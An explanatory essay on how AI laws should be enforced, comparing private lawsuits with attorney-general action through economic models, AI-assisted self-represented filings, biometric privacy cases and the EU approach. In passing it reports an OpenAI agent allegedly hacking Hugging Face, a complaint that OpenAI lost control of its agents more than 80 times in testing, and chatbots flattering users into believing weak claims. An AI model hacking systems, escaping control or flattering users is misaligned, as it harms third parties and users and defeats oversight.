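A company deciding how carefully to check its software updates should consider the expected sanction, which is the chance of enforcement times the amount it would have to pay. For the company to take the right amount of care, the expected sanction should roughly equal the harm. The missing notice does $1 million of harm and has a one-in-twenty chance of leading to a case, so the company should have to pay $20 million if a case is brought.

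After the legislature set the sanction at $20 million, an attorney general's office could keep bringing one case in twenty. Private lawyers who receive a share of the sanction would probably bring more, because the large award would lead more of them to look for cases. If they raised the chance of enforcement to one in two, the expected sanction would be $10 million, ten times the harm.

Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, developed a general theorem about this problem. They were responding to the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, who had proposed letting private enforcers catch offenders and keep the fines, and they noted that antitrust class actions already worked much like that. In their model, firms compete to convict offenders, and the first to succeed receives the whole fine. Catching offenders uses up resources but collecting a fine costs nothing,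 so the cheapest way to deter an offense is to catch few offenders and fine them heavily. A legislature therefore sets the fine above the harm, but a higher fine makes each conviction more profitable, so private firms pursue more offenders. Even if the legislature chose the best possible fine for private enforcement, firms would catch more offenders than they should.

The result also depends on who owns the right to sue. A single owner of all the claims would enforce less than competing firms do, because it would take into account that each conviction reduces the future supply of offenders. If only victims can sue or sell their claims, enforcement falls between those two levels, though it is still too high in the model. California's SB 243 and Oregon's SB 1546, which limit suits to injured people, are closest to the victim-only case.

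One remedy is for the state to take part of the money, so that the company pays the full amount and the enforcer receives less, but Landes and Posner saw that this gives both sides a reason to settle privately. If a company owes $20 million and the state would take half, the plaintiffs would receive only $10 million, so they and the company both do better with a private deal for $15 million. The state then gets nothing, and the company pays $5 million less than the statute intended.

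The theorem is weaker evidence for public enforcement than it may seem. Landes and Posner compared private enforcers with an ideal public agency, and said that a case for public enforcement would require a comparison with real agencies. An attorney general's office that never hears about missing notices is far from their ideal. They also assumed that the enforcer keeps the whole fine, whereas a class lawyer receives perhaps a quarter. The theorem does give drafters a reason not to copy a large public penalty into a private right of action, because legislators may have set the penalty high expecting officials to seek it rarely.

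### When private suits help the public

In Landes and Posner's model, private enforcers always do too much. In Shavell (1982), *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, there can be too many suits or too few. A plaintiff deciding whether to sue counts their own legal costs but not the defendant's or the court's, which leads to too many suits. But the plaintiff also has no reason to count the suit's effect on how carefully other companies behave, which can lead to too few. Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, extended the argument to settlement and spending on trials.

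Two examples from his 2003 text show both errors. In the first, an accident has a 10 percent chance of happening, whatever anyone does, and causes a loss of $10,000. Suing costs the victim $3,000 and the defendant $2,000. Every victim sues, because $10,000 is more than $3,000. The suits prevent no accidents and add an average of $500 in legal costs for each potential accident.

In the second example, the loss is only $1,000, and a $10 precaution would reduce the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent. No victim will spend $3,000 to recover $1,000, so companies don't take the precaution, and the expected loss is $100. If victims did sue, companies would spend the $10, and the total expected cost, including legal bills for the remaining accidents, would fall to $70. Suits that cost $5,000 to recover $1,000 would be worth having, because the threat of them would prevent most of the accidents.

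For AI laws, this suggests considering what compliance costs a company before deciding how much to encourage lawsuits. A missing chatbot notice resembles the second example because the harm to each user is small and running an automated test for the notice after every update costs little. If a duty covers something that no developer yet knows how to prevent reliably, such as every harmful reply in millions of conversations, suits over individual failures look more like the first example. The same product can present both problems, which is a reason to give different duties different remedies.

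Shavell concludes that no fee rule corrects the number of suits in general. In the second example, one-way fee-shifting would persuade the victims to sue, because they are sure to win, and everyone would be better off. But in the first example, it would encourage suits that achieve nothing.

A separate argument for making liable companies pay legal costs applies whether or not the number of suits is right. If a company causes $10,000 of harm, and the resulting suit costs the victim $3,000 and the court $1,000, the company has cost society $14,000 besides its own legal bill. If it pays only $10,000, it will take too little care. Shavell adds that the extra $4,000 need not go to the plaintiff, and that the state should receive it where too many people already sue.

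### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas assumed that both sides know the same things. In a case over an AI product, the company usually knows far more, because it has the logs that show how many users missed a notice and who decided to ship the update. Shavell gives an example in which the defendant knows more than the plaintiff, damages are $100,000, and each side's costs are $10,000. Ten percent of defendants are certain to lose, 60 percent have a 50 percent chance of losing, and 30 percent have a 20 percent chance. A plaintiff who can't tell them apart does best by demanding $60,000, which the first two groups pay, while the third goes to trial.

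The companies with the best defenses are therefore the ones that go to trial, so counting trial verdicts would make the whole industry look more innocent than it is. A statute can narrow the gap by requiring companies to keep records and disclose them early, though companies would have to pay to produce them.

People also care about risk, not just the average outcome. In another of Shavell's examples, each side spends $80,000 on a $100,000 claim. Under the American rule, winning leaves the plaintiff $100,000 better off than losing. Under two-way fee-shifting, the difference is $260,000, and losing means owing $160,000. An ordinary person may refuse that gamble even with excellent odds. For a large developer, a 5 percent chance of losing $10 million is an ordinary business risk, but that loss could put a small developer out of business, so the small one will pay more to avoid the risk. Where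 a statute counts every fingerprint scan as a new violation, even a large company may face a sum it can't risk having to pay.

The fee rule that makes a suit possible can also make it more expensive, because a party that expects to recover its fees has reason to spend more. For a plaintiff with a 70 percent chance of winning and recovering fees, an extra $1,000 of a lawyer's time costs only $300 on average, so it is worth buying even if it adds just $500 to the expected judgment. Under two-way fee-shifting, both sides have this incentive, and their growing bills add to the amount at stake.

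Finally, a settlement may reflect more than the value of the plaintiff's claim. A company that expects one defeat to bring a hundred similar suits will pay more than the claim is worth, while one that wants a reputation for never settling will pay less. If a company pays a family partly to keep quiet about a dangerous chatbot, both may be satisfied with the price, but other families won't learn of the danger from the case.

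### When AI tools cut the cost of suing

AI tools that draft complaints and explain procedure reduce the cost of suing, especially for people without lawyers. The user with the $1,000 claim and a 60 percent chance of winning would sue under the American rule if Cp fell below $600, and under one-way fee-shifting if it fell below $1,500. Under two-way fee-shifting, the user wouldn't sue even with free legal help, because they would still face a 40 percent chance of owing the company $30,000.

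Filings by people without lawyers have risen steeply. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented party stayed near 11 percent for two decades but had reached 16.8 percent by fiscal year 2025. There were 41,490 such cases that year, compared with an average of 23,210 before 2023. Cases with lawyers on both sides did not decline. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that plaintiffs without lawyers filed 22.3 percent of cases in the last quarter of that year. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports that the employment law firm Fisher Phillips counted 49 percent more self-represented employment suits in 2025.

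AI-written text is also appearing in the complaints. Shah and Levy ran a detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year, including those written by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports Stanford research that found signs of AI use in more than a third of civil suits, excluding debt collection, filed in 2026 in the state courts of San Francisco and Santa Clara counties.

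Shah and Levy say that none of this proves AI caused the increase. An official at the National Center for State Courts, quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, suggests rising consumer debt and defaults as another possible cause. But the pattern of filings fits AI better. Financial hardship should also leave more defendants without lawyers, but their number fell slightly while the number of plaintiffs without lawyers roughly doubled. The growth is concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit and other cases where writing the complaint is much of the work, with almost none in patent and securities cases.

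AI may not explain all of the 55 percent overall rise in self-represented filings. Cohen-Sasson's text measure detects AI-style drafting in only about 14 percent of recent complaints written without a court form in the two categories studied. Either the measure misses a lot of AI use, which is likely when people edit the text, or something else also brought people to court.

The new plaintiffs aren't winning more often. Complaints that Cohen-Sasson's measure flagged contained more legal citations than unflagged ones, but judges dismissed them more often (61.1 percent versus 53.6 percent). One explanation offered in *The New Pro Se* is that people give less weight to merit in deciding whether to file when a complaint costs almost nothing to write. Another is that chatbots tend to agree with users and so persuade them that they have a case.

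Shah and Levy, by contrast, found little change in how self-represented cases end. Judges dismissed about 60 percent of the quickly resolved cases before AI tools spread and 63 percent afterward. This is compatible with Cohen-Sasson's finding, because Shah and Levy compared all such cases over time, while Cohen-Sasson compared two groups within the recent period. Both studies can cover only cases that have ended, and many of the newest are still pending.

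These suits can hurt defendants even though they rarely succeed. Plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96 percent of the time from 1998 to 2017, according to a 2018 study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. At those odds, a $1,000 claim is worth $40 on average. Filing it in a state court would cost about $200, based on Shah and Levy's estimate that the federal fee of $405 is roughly twice the median state fee. The expected judgment alone therefore doesn't justify filing, but a settlement might. If getting the case dismissed would cost the company $5,000, it would pay up to $5,040 to settle. A plaintiff whose chatbot writes the next motion for free has little reason to stop, so the threat to continue is credible.

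Defendants' costs seem to be rising. Self-represented cases filed in the second quarter of 2025 averaged 23.3 docket entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before the AI tools, and the average for cases with lawyers also rose. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* describes longer motions to dismiss and more disputes over evidence, which defense firms have to answer regardless of merit. The number of settlements in the self-represented cases that Shah and Levy could follow for 180 days rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter. Most of that rise reflects the larger number of cases, and the data do not separate fair payments from nuisance payments.

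AI's effect on settlement depends on whose costs fall. If AI makes suing cheaper and defending more expensive, companies will pay more to avoid a fight. If it makes lawyers on both sides more productive, the parties save less by settling. In the $10 million class case, combined costs of $3 million let the two sides settle even when their estimates of the plaintiffs' chances differ by 20 percentage points, a difference worth $2 million. If AI cut those costs to $1.8 million, they would go to trial over the same disagreement. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, predicts more suits and a weaker incentive to settle for this reason, particularly in tort law, where the parties usually have no contract that could have prevented the dispute. If the share of weak claims grows large enough, companies may stop making early offers to anyone, as in Shavell's example with the 44 percent threshold.

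Judges may respond by making it harder to sue. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, expects pressure for higher filing fees and stricter rules on what a complaint must contain, and warns that both would also keep out people with good claims, especially poor people. Stricter pleading rules may not work for long, because they screen out weak cases by requiring effort that AI tools can supply. Arbel would rather have courts use AI to handle more cases.

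A legislature that writes a private right of action into an AI law can't wait for the courts to resolve this. If the bill would be tolerable only because few people could afford to sue, the bill itself needs to limit which injuries qualify or how much a plaintiff can win.

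## Choosing public officials, private plaintiffs or both

The simplest way for a legislature to limit lawsuits under an AI law is to let only public officials bring them. Two groups of lawyers disagree about whether to do this. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), in *People-First Chatbot Bill*, offer a model statute that both officials and users can enforce. They work for the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. Goldberg and Hansen (October 2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, want legislatures to state expressly that nobody can sue privately to enforce an AI regulation. They wrote the paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank.

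Both groups have a professional interest in the answer. Goldberg is managing partner of the Washington office of Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies, and Hansen is an associate there. The firm would earn fees from defending new suits, but its clients would have to pay them. People who work for organizations that campaign for stronger consumer protection wrote the model bill, and judges sometimes direct unclaimed settlement money to such organizations.

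### What private suits add

The model bill lets users sue over breaches of its privacy and notice rules. A winning user can collect $5,000 for each privacy violation or $5,000 in total for all notice violations, or actual damages if those are higher, plus attorney's fees. The bill declares that a violation is itself an injury in fact. If the company in the missing-notice example broke this law, its 20,000 users could claim $100 million, which is five times the figure under California's SB 243 and a hundred times the assumed harm.

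The best argument for letting private plaintiffs sue is that it adds enforcers without adding to the state budget. EPIC's *State Attorneys General & Privacy* (2025) counted just over 220 privacy cases and settlements by 56 state and territorial attorneys general from 2020 to 2024, or about 44 a year for the whole country. Private plaintiffs filed 2,788 suits in 2024 under a single federal law on unwanted calls and texts, according to Goldberg and Hansen. Private suits produce more enforcement, although the number of suits doesn't show how many were worth bringing.

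Advocates also point out that victims know things officials don't. This is true of anything a user can see, such as a missing notice or a chat log that a parent finds on a child's phone, but much less true of what happens inside a company. A user can't tell whether a provider trained its model on their conversations without consent, which the model bill forbids. An official can often demand documents before suing, while a private plaintiff usually has to file a complaint and persuade a judge not to dismiss it before getting any. California's attorney general served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued in November.

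Private plaintiffs don't depend on an official's budget or politics. When choosing cases, Minnesota's attorney general's office weighs the number of people affected, the severity of the harm, its own expertise and the elected attorney general's priorities, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. The first three are sensible reasons to choose a case, but the fourth can change at an election. Tech Policy Press criticizes attorneys general who put politically salient cases ahead of ones that would serve people better. Private lawyers, however, tend to choose cases against defendants who can pay.

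Finally, a court can't decide what a vague statute means until someone litigates the question. If Oregon's companion chatbot law had only official enforcers and they settled every case, companies might never learn how to count violations. Private suits bring more questions to court, but class actions usually settle too, so drafters should answer foreseeable questions in the statute.

### What officials can do that private lawyers can't

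Goldberg and Hansen argue mainly from prosecutorial discretion, an official's freedom to decide that a breach isn't worth pursuing. When an AI system produces a harmful result, the fault may lie with the developer, the company that deployed the system, or the user. An official can investigate who was at fault and let a company that acted carefully correct the problem. A private lawyer who earns money from each breach has less reason to do that. In California, before voters tightened the law in 2004, private lawyers sued car dealers for writing "APR" instead of "Annual Percentage Rate" and nail salons for using one bottle of polish on several customers.

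This is a good argument against large fixed sums for trivial breaches, but a weaker one against all private suits, since a statute can require proof of harm or reduce the damages. Goldberg and Hansen also exaggerate when they write that private lawyers would keep the statutory penalties. The money belongs to the plaintiffs, and the lawyers take a share or collect a separate fee.

They are partly right that injured people can already sue under existing law. Litigants have filed dozens of private suits against OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A family claiming that a chatbot contributed to a death can seek enough money to interest a lawyer, but existing law is much less useful to someone who lost a $20 subscription. Goldberg and Hansen reported that state AI bills with private rights of action had failed, but Governor Newsom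 signed SB 243, which includes one, that same month.

Critics of private enforcement also warn of inconsistent rulings, because different judges may read the same words differently. Suits by public officials can create the same risk. Eight states sued OpenAI separately in October 2026, and Florida had sued earlier. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the same claims are now before nine state courts. Many of the private suits in California, by contrast, are in one coordinated proceeding. The risk of conflicting rulings therefore depends partly on how courts group cases, whether officials or private plaintiffs file them.

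### Texas and Illinois

Texas and Illinois both require companies to get consent before collecting biometric data such as face scans and fingerprints. Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law, while people in Illinois can sue for themselves under BIPA. The table shows how the two states dealt with Facebook's "tag suggestions", a feature that recognized faces in uploaded photographs.

| | Texas | Illinois |
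|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Attorney general | Users, in a class action |
| Year of the suit | 2022 | 2015 |
| Settlement | $1.4 billion, announced in 2024 | $650 million, approved in 2021 |
| Who receives the money | The state, which pays its outside lawyers | Users, after lawyers' fees |

The clearest weakness in Texas's enforcement is the long delay. JURIST's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas* (2024) dates the law to 2001 and the law firm Hunton dates it to 2009, probably because Texas moved an earlier provision into its present code that year. Even counting from 2009, about 13 years passed before the attorney general sued Meta in February 2022 and Google that October, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Biometric Privacy Trends in the United States* (2022). Meta had announced in November 2021, before Texas sued, that it was shutting down Facebook's face recognition system, although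 the Texas Attorney General's Office described the settlement as stopping the company's practice.

The law may still have had some effect in those years. In 2018 Google kept users in Illinois and Texas from using a feature that matched selfies to museum portraits. A company's lawyers may take a statute seriously even if nobody has enforced it, especially when, as in Texas, the penalty can reach $25,000 per violation.

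Texas brought its first cases against two of the world's richest companies. Private lawyers in Illinois sued rich technology companies too, but they also sued many employers over fingerprint scans. An employee in Texas whose boss scanned fingerprints without consent had to hope that the attorney general would take an interest. This kind of under-enforcement is hard to see in settlement totals, because two large payments can make a law look well enforced.

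The $1.4 billion goes to the state rather than to the people whose faces Meta scanned. Meta pays it over five years, and the attorney general's office would not say whether the money would go into the general fund, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). Texas had hired two private law firms on contingency, so they would be paid only if the state won or settled. They received $143 million of the settlement, according to an investigation by the Tribune and ProPublica. That is about 10 percent, a smaller share than lawyers in class actions often receive.

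The hourly cost was still very high. One of the firms, Keller Postman, billed $93.36 million for some 28,000 hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Keller Postman, McKool Smith Bill Texas $136 Million in Meta Win* (2024). That is about $3,300 an hour. The firm's contract allowed the lesser of 11 percent of the settlement and four times its ordinary hourly charges. ProPublica reports that one day's work on the case by a Keller Postman lawyer who had previously worked for the attorney general cost $24,570, compared with $641 at the lawyer's old state salary. Texas didn't seek competing bids, and several of the outside lawyers it has hired had personal or political ties to Attorney General Ken Paxton. Paxton has defended hiring outside lawyers by arguing that technology companies can overwhelm his office's own lawyers.

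The arrangement weakens Goldberg and Hansen's premise that public enforcement is free of the profit motive. Bloomberg Law's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* (2025) found that plaintiffs' firms regularly pitch ready-made cases to attorneys general. In that article, Marc Zwillinger, a lawyer who has defended technology companies against states, says that official and private suits are "becoming the same".

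Outside lawyers who are paid according to the money they recover also have little reason to bargain for changes in a company's conduct. Google settled with Texas for $1.375 billion over both location tracking and biometric data, and Norton Rose Fulbright billed the state $156.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Norton Rose Fulbright Bills Texas $156 Million in Google Win* (2026). Google's spokesperson said the settlement would impose no new restrictions on its practices. A coalition of 40 states had earlier settled location claims against Google for only $392 million, but required new disclosures, limits on sharing location data with advertisers and an annual compliance report.

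If only officials can enforce a statute, it should set rules for how they hire outside lawyers. Florida requires its attorney general to justify a contingency-fee contract in writing and to seek bids for most of these contracts, and it caps the fee at $50 million. A drafter could also require a judge to review the fee, as in a class action.

The comparison can't show which system works better in general. The two laws differ in their penalties and consent rules as well as in who enforces them. The results also aren't independent, because Texas made allegations similar to those in the Illinois class action after that case had settled for $650 million. The settlements don't show how many companies obeyed either law, which is what a legislature most needs to know. The Texas example does show that a law that only public officials can enforce can go unenforced for more than a decade and still lead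 to large payments.

### How much an attorney general's office can do

Staffing varies so much between states that the same clause could work in one and fail in another. The table combines figures from ProPublica, Bloomberg Law and IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Most date from 2024 or 2025.

| Office | Staff or budget |
|---|---|
| Texas attorney general | More than 700 attorneys in total; over $5 million in 2024 for enforcing the state's new privacy law |
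| California Privacy Protection Agency | $12.3 million; about a dozen attorneys and technologists in enforcement |
| Colorado attorney general | Under $6.7 million and roughly 45 employees for all consumer protection and antitrust work |
| Maryland attorney general | $12.5 million for consumer protection |
| Nebraska attorney general | Six or seven consumer lawyers |
| Utah and Virginia attorneys general | One full-time privacy attorney each |

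One firm spent 28,000 hours on the Meta case. Seven lawyers each working 1,800 hours a year would need more than two years to do that much work, and Nebraska's consumer team could do nothing else during that time. This is a good reason for a small state to hire outside firms, but a weaker one for Texas. Nebraska's attorney general also says contingency fees avoid putting taxpayers' money at risk.

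State attorneys general have been adding specialists to their offices. Texas set up a privacy team in June 2024, which Attorney General Ken Paxton called the largest in the country (Regulatory Oversight, 2024). Troutman's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) finds that state enforcement in these fields has accelerated sharply since 2022, after years of planning and hiring.

The suits against OpenAI show that officials can now move much faster than Texas did. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, and California sued in November. The eight states that sued in October share counsel, and their complaints contain long identical passages, which spreads the cost. Joint action can also change what a company does. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by nearly every state by agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram,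 according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

Even so, these are exceptional cases against some of the world's best-known companies, so a drafter can't infer much from them about whether an attorney general would pursue a ten-day lapse at a little-known company. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, so whether a company is sued may also depend on which party holds the office. A statute with many small duties needs another enforcer or funding for routine checks.

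### Letting officials act first

A legislature can allow private suits but give officials the first chance to act. The federal Clean Water Act requires citizens to notify the polluter, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency 60 days before suing. If the government is already diligently prosecuting the violation in court, the citizen can't start a separate suit. Under a similar clause, a chatbot user who wasn't shown a required notice would report the violation to the attorney general and could sue only if the office did nothing.

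This would prevent the duplicate suits that Goldberg and Hansen criticize, in which private lawyers seek money over a problem that a company has already fixed with regulators. But an office with seven consumer lawyers couldn't read thousands of notices carefully, particularly if AI tools wrote them. An attorney general could also protect a favored company by bringing a weak case that blocks stronger private ones. A statute can guard against that by letting private plaintiffs intervene in the official case.

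A right to cure gives a company time to fix a violation before anyone can penalize it. California's attorney general reported in 2021 that companies had come into compliance in 75 percent of cases where the office sent cure notices under the state's privacy law. Goldberg and Hansen treat this as a success, and it was for those companies' customers. But the figure doesn't cover companies that never received a cure notice, and they have little reason to comply early if a first violation brings only a warning. With a 60-day cure period, the company in the missing-notice example would owe nothing, however careless the update had been. California ended the mandatory cure period in 2023.

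A cure period suits duties that a company can perform late without much harm, such as publishing a policy. It doesn't suit a duty governing how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user, because correcting the response later doesn't help that user. A drafter can allow cure only for the first breach of a listed duty and require the company to compensate anyone it has already hurt.

Exempting small companies from private lawsuits protects those that might settle weak claims because they can't afford to lose. In 2024 Vermont's legislature passed a privacy bill whose private right of action covered only data brokers and companies processing data on at least 100,000 residents. The right would have started in 2027 and expired in 2029. Governor Phil Scott vetoed the bill anyway, objecting that it would hurt mid-sized employers and frighten small businesses. For AI laws, the number of users is probably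 a better threshold than the number of employees, since a company with ten employees can run a chatbot for a million people.

Bounty suits give a private person a share of money owed to the government. Under the federal False Claims Act, a whistleblower files a suit alleging fraud against the government under seal, so that the Justice Department can investigate before the defendant learns of the suit. The department may take over the case, leave it to the whistleblower or ask the court to dismiss it. The whistleblower usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the department takes over and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't.

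The department joins a minority of these suits. The ones it joins usually produce a recovery, while most of the ones it declines fail. The department may be choosing cases that are already strong, or its lawyers and investigators may be strengthening the cases it joins. Success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The department has seldom used its power to have weak cases dismissed, so defendants still have to fight many suits that it has declined to join.

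A drafter who copies this system should therefore not assume that officials will stop bad cases. Asking a judge to end someone else's suit takes work and may look like a favor to the defendant. A better rule might require the plaintiff to get the attorney general's written consent by a deadline, so that a suit cannot proceed if an overworked office fails to respond. That would reduce over-enforcement but make enforcement depend again on an official's time and priorities.

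### Suing before anyone is hurt

When a developer breaches a duty meant to prevent a catastrophe, like those in the frontier-model laws, it may be years before anyone has an injury to sue over. Suing after the harm occurs isn't enough, since a developer can't pay damages greater than everything it owns. Goldberg and Hansen cite the Supreme Court's example of a reckless driver who swerves near a woman's car without hitting it. She can't sue for damages in federal court over a danger that never materialized, although a federal court may order a defendant to remove a risk that is imminent and substantial. State courts aren't bound by the federal injury requirement, so a legislature could let a wider group of plaintiffs sue there if the state's constitution allows it.

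In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss-of-control dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group can publicize the alleged violation, but only the attorney general can seek a penalty.

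SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The attorney general instead sued OpenAI under older law, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and violated the Unfair Competition Law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). OpenAI responded that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge and that the suit singles the company out.

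Hugging Face could sue over its own losses, but a member of the public who only fears the next incident probably could not. In California, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only after suffering some special injury from it, and can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only after losing money or property. The attorney general can bring either claim without showing such an injury or loss.

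Giving these cases to officials also has a practical advantage. Some of the October suits ask courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless the company can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order would affect everyone who uses or competes with the model. If any resident could seek one, a developer might face conflicting orders from many judges, and a competitor could pay for a suit to delay a release. Even the model chatbot bill lets only officials enforce its monthly risk assessments.

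Officials will often learn of such a breach only from employees, but late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of workers it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A legislature could protect contractors and more employees, and could add a bounty for reporting, though it would have to be large to matter. Even 25 percent of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is only $250,000, less than some engineers at these companies earn in a year and might lose by speaking up.

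If a legislature doesn't trust the attorney general to act, it could let a qualified organization sue for an injunction after 60 days' notice and recover attorney's fees but not damages. The law should limit these suits to duties a judge can check easily, such as whether a developer has published its safety plan. The Midas Project could then enforce the duty to publish without asking a jury to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

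### The European Union

The European Union relies mainly on public authorities to enforce its AI Act of 2024. National authorities supervise most AI systems, and the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. Fines for prohibited uses can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach, but the act gives that person no right to damages.

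The Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. These rules would have addressed the information gap between users and AI companies without creating statutory damages. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.

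Europeans can still sue in some circumstances. A revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm and some property losses without proving that the company was careless. Approved consumer organizations can also bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act that harm consumers. In most member states, whichever side loses pays at least part of the winner's costs.

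This is close to the division Goldberg and Hansen recommend, in which authorities enforce the rules and injured people sue for compensation. It works only if the authorities exist and have staff, and many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for designating theirs. Without a working authority, a user who received no notice but suffered no harm can turn only to a consumer organization.

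## Setting the injury and the sum: what biometric privacy suits show

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) lets a worker sue for $1,000 if an employer scans their fingerprint without the required notice, even if the worker lost no money. Illinois courts and legislators have since had to decide what injury a plaintiff must show and what counts as one violation. For a time, how violations were counted determined whether a single worker could claim $1,000 or $5 million.

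BIPA covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before a company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data, protect the data with reasonable care, and follow limits on selling or disclosing it. Government agencies and many financial institutions are exempt.

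FindLaw's *Illinois Statutes Chapter 740. Civil Liabilities § 14/20. Right of action* reproduces the enforcement clause. "Any person aggrieved by a violation" can sue, and a winner "may recover for each violation" the greater of actual damages and a fixed sum, which is $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. The winner may also recover reasonable attorney's fees, expert witness fees and other costs, and can ask for an injunction. Lawyers have mostly disputed the words "aggrieved," "each" and "may."

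For years hardly anyone used the clause. *Who Benefits from BIPA?* (Harger, 2023) reports that in 2015 users filed four class actions against Facebook and one against the photo company Shutterfly. The publicity probably made the law better known, but the surge in suits came only in 2019. The fixed sums and the fee clause had been in the statute since 2008, so they alone cannot explain the timing.

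### No injury beyond the violation

The legislature had not defined "aggrieved." Stacy Rosenbach sued Six Flags after one of its amusement parks scanned her 14-year-old son's fingerprints for a season pass. The company replied that he had suffered no actual harm and so was not aggrieved. A lower court accepted a distinction between actual and merely "technical" violations, according to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Supreme Court Decides Actual Harm Not Required to Bring Claim*. The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corporation* (2019), holding that a plaintiff "need not allege some actual injury or adverse effect" beyond a violation of their rights under BIPA.

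The best argument for this reading is that nobody can replace a fingerprint. If a thief copies one from an employer's database, the fraud may come years later, and the worker may never learn where the thief got it. A rule that made people wait for provable harm would leave most careless companies unpunished. Harger objects that the legislature wanted to keep biometric data secure, and that paying people whose data never leaked does little for security. This is a stronger objection to the notice rules than to the duty to store data safely. But a consent rule also protects a choice, and a worker who never got the form lost that choice even if the data stayed safe. BIPA sets the same $1,000 for someone who would have refused and someone who would have signed without reading, regardless of how much the choice was worth to them.

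*Rosenbach* changed lawyers' expected profit from a case more than it changed the amount at stake. Suppose a lawyer could represent 800 warehouse workers with claims of $1,000 each, for a third of any recovery, and would have to spend $120,000 on the case. A full recovery would bring a fee of about $267,000, so the case would be worth taking only if the chance of winning were above 45 percent. Before the ruling, a judge might have demanded proof of harm, so a lawyer who put the chance at one in three would have expected to lose about $31,000. If the chance rose to two in three after the ruling, the lawyer would expect to make about $58,000.

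Filings rose, as this would predict. *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) counted 12 BIPA cases in federal court in 2018 and 173 in 2020. Companies also installed more biometric systems in those years, which gave lawyers more to sue over, but adoption didn't rise fourteenfold as filings did.

### Why federal courts may refuse the same case

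*Rosenbach* bound only courts that apply Illinois law on who may sue. In federal court, the Constitution also requires a plaintiff to have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy.

In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a man sought statutory damages under a federal credit reporting law from a people-search website whose profile of him falsely said he was married and had a graduate degree. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a breach of a statute does not automatically amount to a concrete injury, and sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether he had suffered one. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports had been sent to outside businesses could sue over the false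 match. The other 6,332 could not, because the mark had stayed in the bureau's own files, even though Congress had given all of them a right to damages.

These decisions don't bind state courts, because the limit comes from Article III of the Constitution, which defines the power of federal courts. An Illinois judge can therefore award $1,000 to a worker whose case a federal judge couldn't hear.

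Plaintiffs typically file BIPA class actions in state court, and companies then move them to federal court, where judges may find that nobody has standing, as Fensom and colleagues describe. Without standing, the federal court lacks jurisdiction and has to send the case back to state court. The company has the burden of showing that the case belongs in federal court, so it may have to argue that the plaintiff suffered a real injury and then argue at trial that the injury was trivial.

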